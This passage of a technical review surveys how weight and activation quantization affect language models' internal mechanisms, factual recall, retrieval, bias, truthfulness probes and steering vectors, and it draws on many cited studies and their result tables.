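| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.42 | 12.26 | 9.73 | 10.20 | 11.12 |
| Llama3-8B | 5.62 | 10.68 | 5.95 | 6.42 | 9.27 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 5.60 | 8.67 | 6.05 | 6.13 | 7.61 |
| Llama3-70B | 2.66 | 5.25 | 2.73 | 2.94 | 4.73 |

Clean gate outputs alone undid most of the damage, while clean attention outputs helped much less. In Llama3-8B with 3-bit NormalFloat weights (the format family of NF4), restoring all gate weights to 16 bits lowered perplexity only from 11.02 to 10.45, but giving the 3-bit gates clean inputs lowered it to 6.53. The 3-bit gates still work when their inputs are accurate, as expected under signal degradation.

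Wang, Wang and colleagues concluded from neurons' contributions to the right answer that quantization mainly affects the last layers, although in Llama3-8B the contributions fell in the middle-to-late layers and rose at the end. Their finding is compatible with errors starting in earlier layers, because those errors can reduce the contributions of later neurons. When Chang and colleagues restored the last seven layers of 3-bit Mistral-Nemo-12B to 16 bits, perplexity only fell from 8.67 to 8.05, because precise late layers can't make up for errors that have already accumulated.

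### Repairs that work at 4 bits and fail at 2

If 4-bit errors are accumulated noise, protecting the most sensitive weights should recover many facts. For Llama and Mistral, Zhou and colleagues kept the first two layers at 8 bits, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight. For Qwen3 and Gemma-2, where sensitivity is spread out, they protected weights with high kurtosis, at an average of 4.1 bits. They then found the layer whose logit-lens prediction was most confident and multiplied its logits by between 2 and 9.

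| Model | Accuracy on failure set, protection only | Protection and amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.9% | 75.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 66.9% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.2% | 79.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.9% | 64.1% |

The jump for Qwen3 is the most revealing. Amplification adds no new information, so for many facts the right answer must already have been present in an intermediate layer.

The starting accuracy of 0% makes the repairs look better than they are. For Llama, the 28% that AWQ achieved is a fairer baseline, and 68% is still far above it. The results also leave out the robust set, so the repairs might have broken some facts that the 4-bit model had right. Amplification carries this risk because it favors whatever an intermediate layer predicts.

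Neither protecting sensitive weights nor EoRA, which adds a small correction matrix to compensate for rounding error, repaired the 2-bit models. In another test, the early layers ran at 8 or 4 bits and the rest at 2 bits. The residual stream's similarity to the original stayed above 0.9 until the first 2-bit layer and then collapsed, so the 2-bit layers couldn't preserve the signal even when their input was good.

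### Three bits, AWQ and trained 2-bit models

The pattern appears with AWQ as well as GPTQ. With AWQ, Llama's accuracy on the failure set was 28.2% at 4 bits, 18.0% at 3 bits and zero at 2 bits, and the internal measures again distinguished the 2-bit model from the other two. Nearly 80% of gate signs flipped in the 2-bit model's middle layers, more than random signs would give, so AWQ's 2-bit error must push many gates in a consistent direction.

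At 3 bits, the internal measures look similar to those at 4 bits but worse, and Zhou and colleagues class this damage as signal degradation. Performance can still fall severely, as Llama's does on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and GSM8K (math word problems).

| Test | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.4% | 61.4% | 49.1% | 24.2% |
| GSM8K | 56.8% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 1.0% |

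At 3 bits, the model has lost most of its ability to solve math problems, although its main activation directions are partly preserved. Similar internals therefore don't guarantee similar performance on multi-step tasks, where a small error at one step can make the later steps wrong.

Further training can prevent collapse at 2 bits. In *ParetoQ*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) continued training models with the rounding in place and obtained 2-bit models that were as accurate for their memory size as 3-bit ones. During this training, the weights changed by 10–20% in 3-bit and 4-bit models and by about 40% in models at 2 bits or below. Liu and colleagues suggest that the 3-bit and 4-bit models compensate for rounding error, while those at 2 bits or below build new representations. However, the coarser grid may partly explain the larger changes, and they inferred the new representations from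 weights without examining activations. If they are right, a researcher should treat a 2-bit model trained this way more like a separate model and refit any tools made on the original.

### Studying mechanisms in a 4-bit copy

For studying factual recall, a 4-bit copy of a model seems good enough to find the important token positions and layers. It is less suitable for measuring the strength of an effect or identifying individual heads. A researcher who can run the original model even briefly can select prompts that both versions answer correctly, since their internals match best on those prompts.

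Quantization can also make a research method fail even when the mechanism it looks for is intact. In *PAHQ*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran ACDC, an automated circuit search, on GPT-2 with the names task about John and Mary. ACDC patches one connection at a time and discards it if the output barely changes. It became much worse at identifying the known circuit when all weights and activations were in an 8-bit floating-point format. Many patching effects were so small that they rounded to zero, or disappeared when the model added them to larger numbers. In this format, for example, neighboring values between 16 and 32 are 2 apart, so 16 plus 0.5 rounds back to 16.

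Wang, Yang and colleagues largely solved the problem by keeping the attention head under test at 32 bits and the other heads at 8 bits. They also kept everything outside attention at 16 bits, which may account for part of the improvement. Weight-only quantization mostly avoids the problem because the activations that carry a patch's effect stay at 16 bits.

The evidence that 4-bit models use the same mechanism is narrow. The patching and zeroing results are for Llama-3.1-8B on single-token facts, and the results for the other three models cover only where the damage starts and how to repair it. On MMLU and GSM8K, Zhou and colleagues measured attention entropy and activation similarity but didn't intervene. Their largest model has 9 billion parameters. Chang and colleagues patched a 70B model, but they measured perplexity and didn't trace how it recalls facts. Both studies rounded only the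 weights, so they don't show whether the same mechanism survives when the activations also have 4 bits.

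## Copying, retrieval and stored facts under four-bit activations

Sathyanarayanan and Xu replaced the error from rounding activations to 4 bits with random noise of the same size, and showed that the rounding error can do far more damage. Rotating the activations before rounding removes most of this difference. With rotation, models can still copy earlier text almost perfectly, but they lose rarely seen facts and some of their ability to find information in the prompt.

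### Replacing the rounding error with noise

Let $\varepsilon = Q(h) - h$ be the error that a quantizer $Q$ adds to an activation vector $h$. A standard approximation for the resulting rise in the model's loss is

$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx \sum_j F_j\, \varepsilon_j^2$$

where $F_j$ measures how sensitive the loss is to coordinate $j$. The errors enter only as squares, so their signs shouldn't matter, and any other error of the same size in each coordinate should do equal damage.

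Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested this prediction with two substitutes for the real rounding error. Matched noise is Gaussian noise with the same average power in each coordinate as the real error. Sign-randomized error keeps the exact size of each rounding error but picks its sign at random.

The experiments used two tasks built from random tokens, so that a model couldn't guess the answer from its knowledge of language. In the induction task, the model has to copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. In the retrieval task, the prompt lists pairs of keys and values, and the model has to recall the value for a given key. The experiments changed the residual stream at one layer, without rotation unless stated, in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-1.7B. The table shows the median share of the original accuracy that remained.

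| Change to the residual stream | Induction | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit rounding | 0.681 | 0.272 |
| 3-bit rounding | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Gaussian noise matched to the 3-bit error | 0.681 | 0.219 |
| 3-bit error with random signs | 0.695 | 0.188 |
| 3-bit rounding after rotation | 0.980 | 0.694 |

At 3 bits, the real quantization error eliminated induction, while Gaussian noise of the same size left about two thirds of it. Randomizing the signs of the error helped just as much as switching to Gaussian noise, so most of the damage must come from the pattern of signs. Induction also recovered gradually as more signs were randomized. Pooled over bit widths from 8 to 2, models kept 73% of their induction accuracy with the real signs, 89% with half randomized and 95% with all randomized.

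Results varied widely between models, which the medians don't show. At 4 bits, GPT-2 small kept 93% of its induction accuracy and Pythia-1.4B kept 1%. At 3 bits, all four models kept less than 5%. But Qwen2.5-32B, which Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested separately, kept 98% at 3 bits and failed only at 2 bits.

Larger models aren't always more robust, though. Perplexity under 4-bit rounding was 1.2 times as high as under matched noise in Pythia-410M, but 356 times as high in Pythia-12B. A bit width that is safe for copying in one model may therefore be unsafe in a larger model of the same family.

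### Why the signs matter

In the earlier example, rounding turned (70, 3, −2, 0.4) into (70, 0, 0, 0). The error, (0, −3, 2, −0.4), is the three small values with their signs reversed, so it cancels a feature that lies along them.

If the errors had random signs, some would strengthen the feature and others would weaken it, and in a long vector these changes would mostly cancel. Suppose a feature is spread evenly over 2,500 small values that all fall in the deadzone. Rounding them to zero deletes the feature, whereas errors of the same size with random signs would typically change its strength by only 2%.

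SAE features move in the direction this explanation predicts. At 4 bits, as an earlier section described, rounding lowers their total strength and matched noise raises it. At 2 bits, rounding lowers it by 4.5% and noise raises it by 2.5%. At 6 and 8 bits, where rounding and noise do similar damage, both changes are close to zero. Noise raises the total because SAE features can't be negative, so it can switch an inactive feature on but can't lower it any further.

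The deadzone is only this destructive when small values share a step size with an outlier. Across 12 models, 3-bit rounding with a separate step for each coordinate gave 1.01 times the perplexity of matched noise. The ratio rose to 37 with one step per token and 856 with a single step for the whole set of activations. Quantizers with the same number of bits can therefore make quite different kinds of error.

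### Rounding every layer's input

Practical W4A4 methods round the input to every linear layer, often after a rotation. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded these inputs to 4 bits without rotation, the models became unusable, with perplexity reaching 142 in Llama-3.2-3B and 35,162 in Qwen3-1.7B. They therefore compared rounding error with matched noise at 6 bits for unrotated models and at 4 bits for rotated ones. The table gives the damage from matched noise divided by the damage from rounding error, so 1 means the two were equally harmful.

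| Model | Setting | Induction | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 bits, no rotation | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6 bits, no rotation | 0.47 | 1.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4 bits, rotated | 1.01 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 bits, rotated | 1.21 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 bits, rotated | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4 bits, rotated | 0.81 | 0.63 |

Rotation makes the quantization error behave much more like noise on induction, but the retrieval results are less clear. In Llama-3.2-3B, matched noise did about 60% as much damage to retrieval as the quantization error, with or without rotation, so some harmful structure must remain in the rotated error.

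Qwen3-4B's results at first looked very different because one type of input was incompletely rotated, as an earlier section described. Matched noise did 1.6 to 2.6 times as much damage to retrieval as the real rounding error. The incompletely rotated input had a large error, but that error harmed retrieval much less than noise of the same size. After a full rotation, the ratio fell to between 0.85 and 0.96. A comparison with noise can therefore wrongly suggest that rounding spares the directions retrieval needs if one badly rotated input dominates the total error.

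Once the error resembles noise, its size matters most. Stochastic rounding rounds up or down at random so that errors average out to zero, but it roughly doubles the error's power. In all four rotated models that Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested, it lowered retrieval accuracy by 6 to 22 percentage points more than ordinary rounding did.

A model with rotated 4-bit activations still copies well. In Llama-3.2-3B, induction accuracy fell only from 97.1% to 95.4%, while retrieval from a list of 16 pairs fell from 52.0% to 43.7%. Rounding the weights to 4 bits as well lowered retrieval by another 4 to 7 points in most models. In Qwen3-1.7B, 4-bit weights instead improved retrieval, which Sathyanarayanan and Xu can't explain.

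Weight rounding alone can also harm retrieval. In Qwen3-8B with 16-bit activations, retrieval accuracy fell from 48.0% to 38.3% with 4-bit AWQ, although perplexity rose only from 19.9 to 21.0. With 4-bit GPTQ, retrieval accuracy was 47.7%.

### Which attention heads carry the damage

To find where retrieval and induction break down, Sathyanarayanan and Xu patched full-precision activations into three rotated models with 4-bit activations. They replaced the outputs of selected attention heads and measured how much of the right answer's lost log-probability came back:

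$$R = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{4-bit}}}{\ell_{\text{full}} - \ell_{\text{4-bit}}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the right answer. They ranked the heads on 500 examples and measured recovery on 500 others. The table's last two columns show how many of the 12 highest-ranked heads for each task helped when restored alone.

| Model | Total heads | Retrieval recovered by top 30 heads | Heads that help alone, retrieval | Heads that help alone, induction |
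|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1,152 | 0.71 | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 0.74 | 1 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 448 | 0.59 | 2 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

A few dozen heads account for most of the retrieval damage, but restoring any one of them has almost no effect. Induction depends on heads that matter individually, and Sathyanarayanan and Xu describe it as a sparse circuit, but the evidence for how those heads connect is weak. Of the roughly 120 connections tested in each of three models, 6, 1 and 3 helped when restored individually, and chance alone would produce about three per model.

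The contrast between retrieval and induction may be partly due to measurement noise. In Qwen3-4B, the top ten heads recovered 0.30 of the retrieval loss (95% interval 0.10 to 0.46) and 0.41 of the induction loss (0.34 to 0.48). The retrieval estimate is less precise, so a small effect from a single head is harder to detect in that task.

Patching also had little induction damage to repair. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on that task had dropped only from 97.8% to 97.2%, so the patching results concern a slight loss of confidence in the right answer rather than a loss of the ability.

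Restoring only the attention patterns of the top 30 heads recovered 47% of Qwen3-4B's retrieval loss, and restoring only the values they read recovered 24%. The intervals for these two results overlap, so the difference is uncertain. For induction, restoring the values recovered more than restoring the attention patterns (44% against 27%).

Matched noise did much of its damage through the same heads in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B. Restoring the top 30 heads recovered 0.96 of the loss in Llama-3.2-3B and 0.55 in Qwen3-1.7B, but nothing measurable in Qwen3-4B. In the first two models, at least, these heads seem to be sensitive to disturbances in general, not just to rounding. The recoveries also show that the rest of the 4-bit model can still use clean outputs from these heads, much as the weight-quantized Llama model in the previous section could use clean activations.

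### Five failed attempts to repair or explain the damage

The damage may be hard to repair even if it is concentrated in a small group of heads. Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested four repairs and one explanation against success criteria they had set in advance, and none met the criteria.

- They strengthened the 30 heads that attend most to the answer. Doubling these heads' outputs in Qwen3-4B raised retrieval accuracy from 42.0% to 54.1%. But it also raised the full-precision model's accuracy, from 51.9% to 60.9%, so it improved retrieval in general without closing the gap.
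- They kept the most important heads at 8 bits. Ten such heads recovered 23–34% of the lost retrieval accuracy for less than 1% of the computation. But even with 30 heads at 8 bits, the models did no better on factual questions or questions about long documents.
- They corrected for shrinkage. The deadzone makes vectors shorter, so they removed the part of the error that lies along the original vector. In the five rotated models, the remaining error did between 83% and 137% as much retrieval damage as the full error.
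- They gave more bits to the directions that affect the loss most and fewer to the others. At an average of 3 bits, this preserved 0.7% of induction accuracy, compared with 0.1% for ordinary rounding and 98% for rotation.
- They tested whether retrieval fails when noise in a head's attention scores exceeds the gap between the right key and its strongest competitor. This explained almost none of the differences between items that failed and items that didn't. In its simplest form, it predicted a failure rate of 1% when the actual rate was 37%.

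The last result means that a researcher studying heads one at a time could measure each retrieval head's attention accurately and still be unable to predict when the quantized model will give a wrong answer.

### Perplexity and lost facts

Unlike retrieval tasks, which put the answer in the prompt, closed-book questions require the model to recall it from training. Sathyanarayanan and Xu asked four models 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, first at full precision and then with rotated 4-bit activations. They used clipping, which sets the step size from a value below the largest one and cuts off anything beyond the grid. They chose the cutoff that gave the lowest perplexity. The percentages in brackets are relative changes.

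| Model | Perplexity | TriviaQA accuracy | NQ-Open accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.81 → 8.36 (+7%) | 56.2% → 50.3% (−10%) | 21.5% → 18.2% (−15%) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.39 → 10.86 (+16%) | 35.5% → 29.6% (−17%) | 14.4% → 11.3% (−22%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.90 → 8.67 (+10%) | 47.3% → 41.1% (−13%) | 22.4% → 17.3% (−23%) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.73 → 9.27 (+6%) | 53.4% → 45.9% (−14%) | 18.0% → 16.0% (−11%) |

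Perplexity rose by 6–16%, while accuracy fell by 10–23%. Sathyanarayanan and Xu conclude that perplexity understates the damage. The percentages alone don't prove this, because perplexity and accuracy are measured on different scales. For Llama, the same change is a 7% rise in perplexity but a 3% rise in average loss.

Better evidence comes from cases where two models have almost the same perplexity, so a developer looking only at perplexity would consider them equivalent, but one loses many more facts. Rounding Llama-3.2-3B's activations without clipping gave a perplexity of 8.84, and adding matched noise instead gave 8.94. Of the 777 questions that the full-precision model answered correctly, the rounded model got 227 wrong and the noisy model got 506 wrong.

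After rotation, Gaussian noise did more harm than rounding, the reverse of the result for unrotated activations. With the signs of the rounding error randomized, the model lost 242 answers, about as many as with the real error, so the signs no longer mattered. The variation in the rounding error's size across coordinates seems to protect the facts, and Gaussian noise doesn't reproduce it. In Qwen3-1.7B the difference between noise and rounding was much smaller, with 211 answers lost to rounding and 247 to noise.

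Perplexity is much better at ranking quantizers. In 33 of 34 pairs of settings for the same model, the setting with the higher perplexity also lost more closed-book accuracy. The random-token retrieval task ranked only 27 of the 34 pairs correctly. Some of the settings were deliberately poor, which must have made many pairs easy to rank, so these results don't show that perplexity can distinguish between two good quantizers.

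Skipping rotation can also cause losses that perplexity hardly reflects. An unrotated Qwen3-1.7B with 6-bit activations had a perplexity of 15.0, close to the 14.2 of a rotated 4-bit version with heavy clipping, but its TriviaQA accuracy was 11 points lower. The other three models didn't have this problem.

### Rare facts and rare words

The facts that models lose are mostly ones that few models get right. For each question a model answered correctly at full precision, Sathyanarayanan and Xu counted how many of the other three models also answered it correctly. With the best 4-bit setting, models lost 43–51% of the answers that no other model got right. Three of the models lost only 6–9% of the answers that all the others got right.

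The exception is Qwen3-1.7B, which answered the fewest questions correctly. It lost 19% of the correct answers it shared with all the other models. A fact that the other models can recall may still be weakly stored in this one. It also lost 43% of the correct answers that no other model gave, but that figure is based on only 18 questions.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested whether the models lost rare facts because they were less sure of them to begin with. They measured each full-precision model's confidence in the right answer and included it in a regression. The odds of losing a fact still fell by more than half for each additional model that knew it, while confidence added little to the prediction.

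Different quantizers also tended to break the same facts in a given model, with an overlap 1.1 to 2.6 times that expected by chance. A researcher who wants to study a fact in both the original and quantized versions of a model should therefore choose a fact that many models can recall.

Weight-only quantization has a similar weakness at very low precision. *Saying, Not Knowing* tested 27 quantized models on 429 rare English words. At about 2.6 bits per weight, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters lost between 20% and 67% of their ability to define the words, but most models above 3 billion parameters kept it. The small model Granite-4.0-H-1B could define "dirge" at 16 bits. After quantization it failed to recognize the word but still used it in a sentence about taking "a dirge through Europe".

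Perplexity was a poor guide to this loss across models. It rose by 44.7% in a model that lost only 3.6% of its definitions, and by 47.6% in one that lost 43.6%. This fits the results for activations, where perplexity ranked settings well within a model but didn't indicate how much knowledge the model had lost.

Rarity doesn't always predict which knowledge is fragile. *Saying, Not Knowing* cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which models with 8 to 9 billion parameters lost more of their accuracy on popular entities than on rare ones. *ACE-Compression* (2026) found that compressed models usually retained broad academic knowledge better than knowledge about particular characters, but the gap was modest under quantization. The effect may depend on how rare a fact is, how a study measures rarity and how large the model is.

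How much performance a model keeps at 3 bits depends heavily on its size and the task. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of five Qwen3 models with GPTQ and measured how much of their above-chance performance remained (*Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*).

| Model | Commonsense | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 55.3% | 15.5% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.2% | 39.0% | 23.5% |
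| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 66.3% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.5% | 77.4% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.7% | 83.6% | 86.4% |

The damage from quantization depended on how strongly a task's activations lined up with the weight error, not just on the error's size. Larger models added less error at each layer and amplified it less in later layers. This advantage disappeared at 2 bits, where every model kept less than 10% of its performance.

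### Answers in the prompt

Quantized models lose less of their score when the answer is in a short passage. The rotated 4-bit models from the closed-book comparison above lost at most 6% on CoQA, which asks questions about short texts. On LongBench's questions about long documents, with inputs of up to 8,000 tokens, the three models that could handle the length lost 8–15%.

*Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) found that 4-bit quantization lowered retrieval accuracy by up to 23% on average with inputs of 128,000 tokens. The drop grew with input length and was up to five times larger in some languages other than English. Tests of copying or retrieval on short English prompts may therefore miss much of the loss.

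### Bias and toxicity

Quantization also changes behavior that has little to do with knowledge. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 13 benchmarks, quantizing weights with GPTQ and AWQ, and weights and activations together with SmoothQuant. The table shows three of the paper's measures for Llama-3.1-8B. The stereotype score comes from BBQ questions whose context doesn't contain the answer, and is higher when the model relies on stereotypes. Toxicity is the share of texts that a classifier flagged as toxic.

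| Setting | MMLU accuracy | Stereotype score | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.1% | 3.8 | 88.9% |
| GPTQ, W4A16 | 58.5% | 6.3 | 87.0% |
| AWQ, W4A16 | 64.8% | 7.0 | 76.6% |
| AWQ, W3A16 | 42.6% | 13.0 | 52.4% |
| SmoothQuant, W8A8 | 65.9% | 5.3 | 87.1% |
| SmoothQuant, W4A8 | 47.5% | 2.3 | 24.8% |

In most settings, the model relied more on stereotypes after quantization. However, SmoothQuant at W4A8 lowered the stereotype score, and Qwen2.5-14B's score of 2.2 hardly changed under most settings. Quantization therefore does not reliably increase reliance on stereotypes.

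The toxicity rates are high because the test prompts ask for toxic text. A quantized model could therefore seem less toxic just because it is worse at following instructions, and Marcuzzi and colleagues did find fewer useful responses under strong quantization. But this can't be the whole explanation, because GPTQ at 4 bits cut Qwen2.5-14B's toxicity from 56.5% to 25.6% while its MMLU accuracy stayed almost the same (79.7% and 79.2%).

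Conclusions about stereotyping also depend on how researchers measure it. When Marcuzzi and colleagues compared the probabilities of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, quantization seemed to reduce bias. Llama-3.1-8B preferred the stereotypical sentence 73.4% of the time at full precision and 65.7% at W4A8, where 50% would mean no preference. But quantization made both kinds of sentence less likely, so the researchers interpret the change as greater uncertainty rather than less bias. Each result comes from a single run, so some of the smaller differences may not be repeatable.

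Averages can also hide changes in individual answers. *Saying, Not Knowing* describes a study by Hua and colleagues of 50 quantized models in which up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased while the overall score stayed the same. Anyone studying the mechanism behind a biased answer should therefore check that the quantized model still gives that answer.

### Truthfulness

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that quantization can bring back knowledge that developers had trained a model to forget. Quantization usually has less effect on whether models can tell true statements from false ones. In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) asked models to label simple statements about facts such as which country a city is in.

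| Llama-3.1-8B | Affirmative statements | Negated statements | TruthfulQA, one correct option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 97.2% | 93.2% | 38.6% |
| 4 bits, AWQ | 95.1% | 91.8% | 36.5% |
| 4 bits, GPTQ | 96.8% | 93.4% | 36.3% |
| 2 bits, AQLM-PV 1x16 | 85.1% | 92.0% | 31.9% |
| 2 bits, AQLM-PV 2x8 | 68.5% | 49.4% | 30.6% |

AQLM-PV is a 2-bit method that represents groups of weights with entries from learned codebooks. Its two versions use codebooks of different size and number, and their results on negated statements differ more than the results at 16 and 4 bits do. At 4 bits, AWQ lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on statements joined by "and" from 91.8% to 73.7%, while GPTQ raised it slightly.

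Fu and colleagues conclude that quantized models are very susceptible to prompts that tell them to lie. But the full-precision models also gave false answers to such prompts, so this isn't evidence that quantization makes models more deceptive.

Fu and colleagues also trained linear classifiers, or probes, to tell true statements from false ones using the activations at each layer. In the upper layers, accuracy was close to 100% for both the original Llama-3.1-8B and its 4-bit AWQ version, even when the prompt told the model to lie. A linear probe can therefore still read this information after weight quantization. However, they don't report testing the original model's probes on the quantized model. If they trained a new probe for each version, the direction that separates true from false could have changed without affecting these results.

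## Steering vectors in quantized models

A developer who serves a 4-bit copy of a 16-bit model can reuse a steering vector from the original or refit it on the copy. Most studies refit the vector, so, as with the truth probes at the end of the previous section, they don't show whether the original would have worked. One study from October 2026 compares the two options and finds little difference for toxicity in two small models.

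### Why an average may resist rounding noise

These studies compute the vector as a difference of means. They run the model on $n$ prompts that have some property and $n$ that don't, average each group's activations at one layer, and subtract:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i^{+}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i^{-})$$

Suppose quantization changes each activation from $h(x)$ to $h(x) + e(x)$. Any part of the error $e$ that is the same for every prompt cancels when one group's mean activation is subtracted from the other's. Random error shrinks as the number of prompts grows, and with 100 prompts per group it is about a seventh as large in the vector as in a single activation. Only error that differs systematically between the two groups remains regardless of the number of prompts.

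Averaging reduces the rounding error in a steering vector. A single SAE feature doesn't get this benefit, because its strength at a token includes all of that token's error. This may be why steering vectors seem to survive 4-bit rounding better than many features do. But the activations the vector is added to, and the layers after it, still contain rounding error.

Researchers usually compare two vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and near 0 for random directions. Even in one unchanged model, different prompts give slightly different vectors. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, estimates how well two vectors should agree if each comes from half of the same prompt set:

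$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{1}{1 + 4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}$$

Here $n$ is the number of prompts per group before the split, $d$ is the width of the residual stream, and $\rho$ is the distance between the group means, in units of the standard deviation of one coordinate within a group. If the cosine between the full-precision and quantized vectors is above the value the formula gives, quantization moved the vector less than changing the prompts would.

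Varshney compared the refusal direction of Qwen2.5-1.5B before and after quantization. This direction is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful requests, which chat models decline, and on harmless ones. With 89 prompts per group, the direction after simulated rounding of the weights to 8 bits had a cosine similarity of 0.9999 with the original. At 4 bits, the similarity was 0.965, a rotation of about 15 degrees. Directions computed from separate halves of the prompt set had a similarity of 0.980 in the 4-bit model and 0.983 in the original, so quantization had barely increased the random error. Some of the 4-bit error must therefore have differed systematically between harmful and harmless prompts.

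A rotation of this size weakens the steering vector only slightly. If the developer adds the old vector to the 4-bit model, the component along the new direction has 96% of the vector's length, and the perpendicular component has 26%. The cosine doesn't measure how the perpendicular component affects the model's behavior.

### Vectors refitted at each precision

In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) measured behavior in four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They steered each model at one layer about halfway through, at FP16, at 8 bits with LLM.int8() and at 4 bits with NF4. One vector made the text more positive or negative, and another made the model's reasoning longer or shorter. They repeated everything five times with fresh examples, each time using the same examples to compute a new vector at each precision.

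The 8-bit vectors had cosine similarities of 0.989 to 0.998 with the full-precision ones, and the 4-bit vectors 0.945 to 0.990. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B's vectors changed most (0.945 to 0.962) and Gemma-2-9B's least (0.988 to 0.990). Bhandari and Wade don't compare these values with the variation between their five samples of examples, so it isn't clear how large a change 0.945 is in practice.

Steering can make a model worse at other tasks, and Bhandari and Wade wanted to know whether quantization raises this cost. Comparing the models at the same strength would be unfair, because a quantized model might need a stronger or weaker push for the same change in behavior. They therefore compared the models at matched behavioral effect. They took a target from the full-precision model, usually half of its largest change in sentiment, and found the strength $\alpha^*$ at which each version reached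 that target. The cost is the drop in accuracy on GSM8K math problems:

$$\mathrm{cost} = \mathrm{accuracy}(0) - \mathrm{accuracy}(\alpha^*)$$

At full precision, sentiment steering reduced performance by 2 to 5 percentage points. The table shows how much larger the reduction was after quantization, in percentage points with 90% intervals. Negative numbers mean that the reduction was smaller in the quantized model. Gemma is missing because it needed a much wider range of steering strengths.

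| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits (NF4) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.1 (−3.9 to +1.6) | +1.4 (−1.6 to +4.3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.2 (−3.9 to +6.3) | +1.2 (−5.5 to +7.9) |
| Mistral-7B | −2.4 (−7.0 to +2.2) | −8.0 (−13.5 to −2.4) |
| Pooled | −1.0 (−2.6 to +0.7) | −1.7 (−6.7 to +3.3) |

Before collecting data, Bhandari and Wade decided to call two performance drops equivalent if the whole interval for their difference lay within 3 points of zero. The pooled 8-bit result meets this standard, and the 4-bit result is inconclusive. A margin of 3 points is generous when the drop itself is only 2 to 5 points, but the 8-bit interval ends at an extra drop of 0.7 points, which is reassuring. At 4 bits, the extra drop could be as high as 3.3 points, enough to double the drop in some models. The 4-bit average also isn't very meaningful, because Mistral differs so much from the other two models.

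Mistral also lost far more accuracy than the other three models from quantization alone. Its GSM8K accuracy fell from 54.5% at FP16 to 48.0% at 8 bits and 36.5% at 4 bits, while the others lost 2 to 5 points at 4 bits. Precision therefore affected Mistral's accuracy far more than steering did.

Bhandari and Wade suggest that steering lowers the 4-bit Mistral's accuracy less than the full-precision model's partly because the 4-bit model has less accuracy to lose. But if steering lowered the full-precision model's math accuracy by at most 5 points, a difference of −8 means that it raised the 4-bit model's by at least 3. A lower starting accuracy could explain a smaller drop but not a gain, so it can't be the whole explanation.

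Quantization changed the steering strength needed for a given sentiment effect only moderately, to between 0.74 and 1.12 times the full-precision value, and in no consistent direction. A developer could probably start from the full-precision strength and adjust it.

Reasoning length was harder to steer at every precision. Qwen's typical answer grew smoothly from 203 to 258 tokens as steering strength increased, but stronger steering produced text that never ended. When steered toward shorter answers, the models cut length by only 12–30% before they abruptly began returning empty answers. Quantization roughly preserved the shape of the curves of answer length against steering strength, as well as the strengths at which the output failed. However, each point on the curves comes from about 10 prompts, so small shifts would be hard to see. The matched-effect comparison also failed here, because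 the method initially treated empty answers as the strongest possible shortening.

None of these experiments tested whether a steering vector from the full-precision model also works in the quantized model. Every quantized model received a vector made from its own activations, and Bhandari and Wade left the other test to later work. The high cosines between the two vectors make it likely that the original would have worked too, but its component perpendicular to the quantized model's vector could still matter. At a cosine of 0.945, that component is about a third as long as the original vector.

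### Reusing the full-precision vector

Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, ran the missing comparison on two base models, Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B. Makarov computed a vector from 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments and added it at the middle layer while the models continued 3,000 fairly toxic prompts. A classifier scored the continuations.

The study also covers clustered maps, which replace the single vector with a shift that depends on the token. These maps sort the toxic and non-toxic activations into clusters, pair the clusters, and shift each token's activation according to the clusters near it. The version Makarov calls selective has 32 clusters and gives most weight to the nearest ones. Rounding could disturb more parts of such a map, so it is a harder test of reuse than a single vector.

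In Granite, the first token is an attention sink with massive activations. Their typical length at the middle layer is 4,146, compared with 14.4 for other tokens. Makarov left the first token out when averaging activations to compute the steering vectors, because it would have dominated the average.

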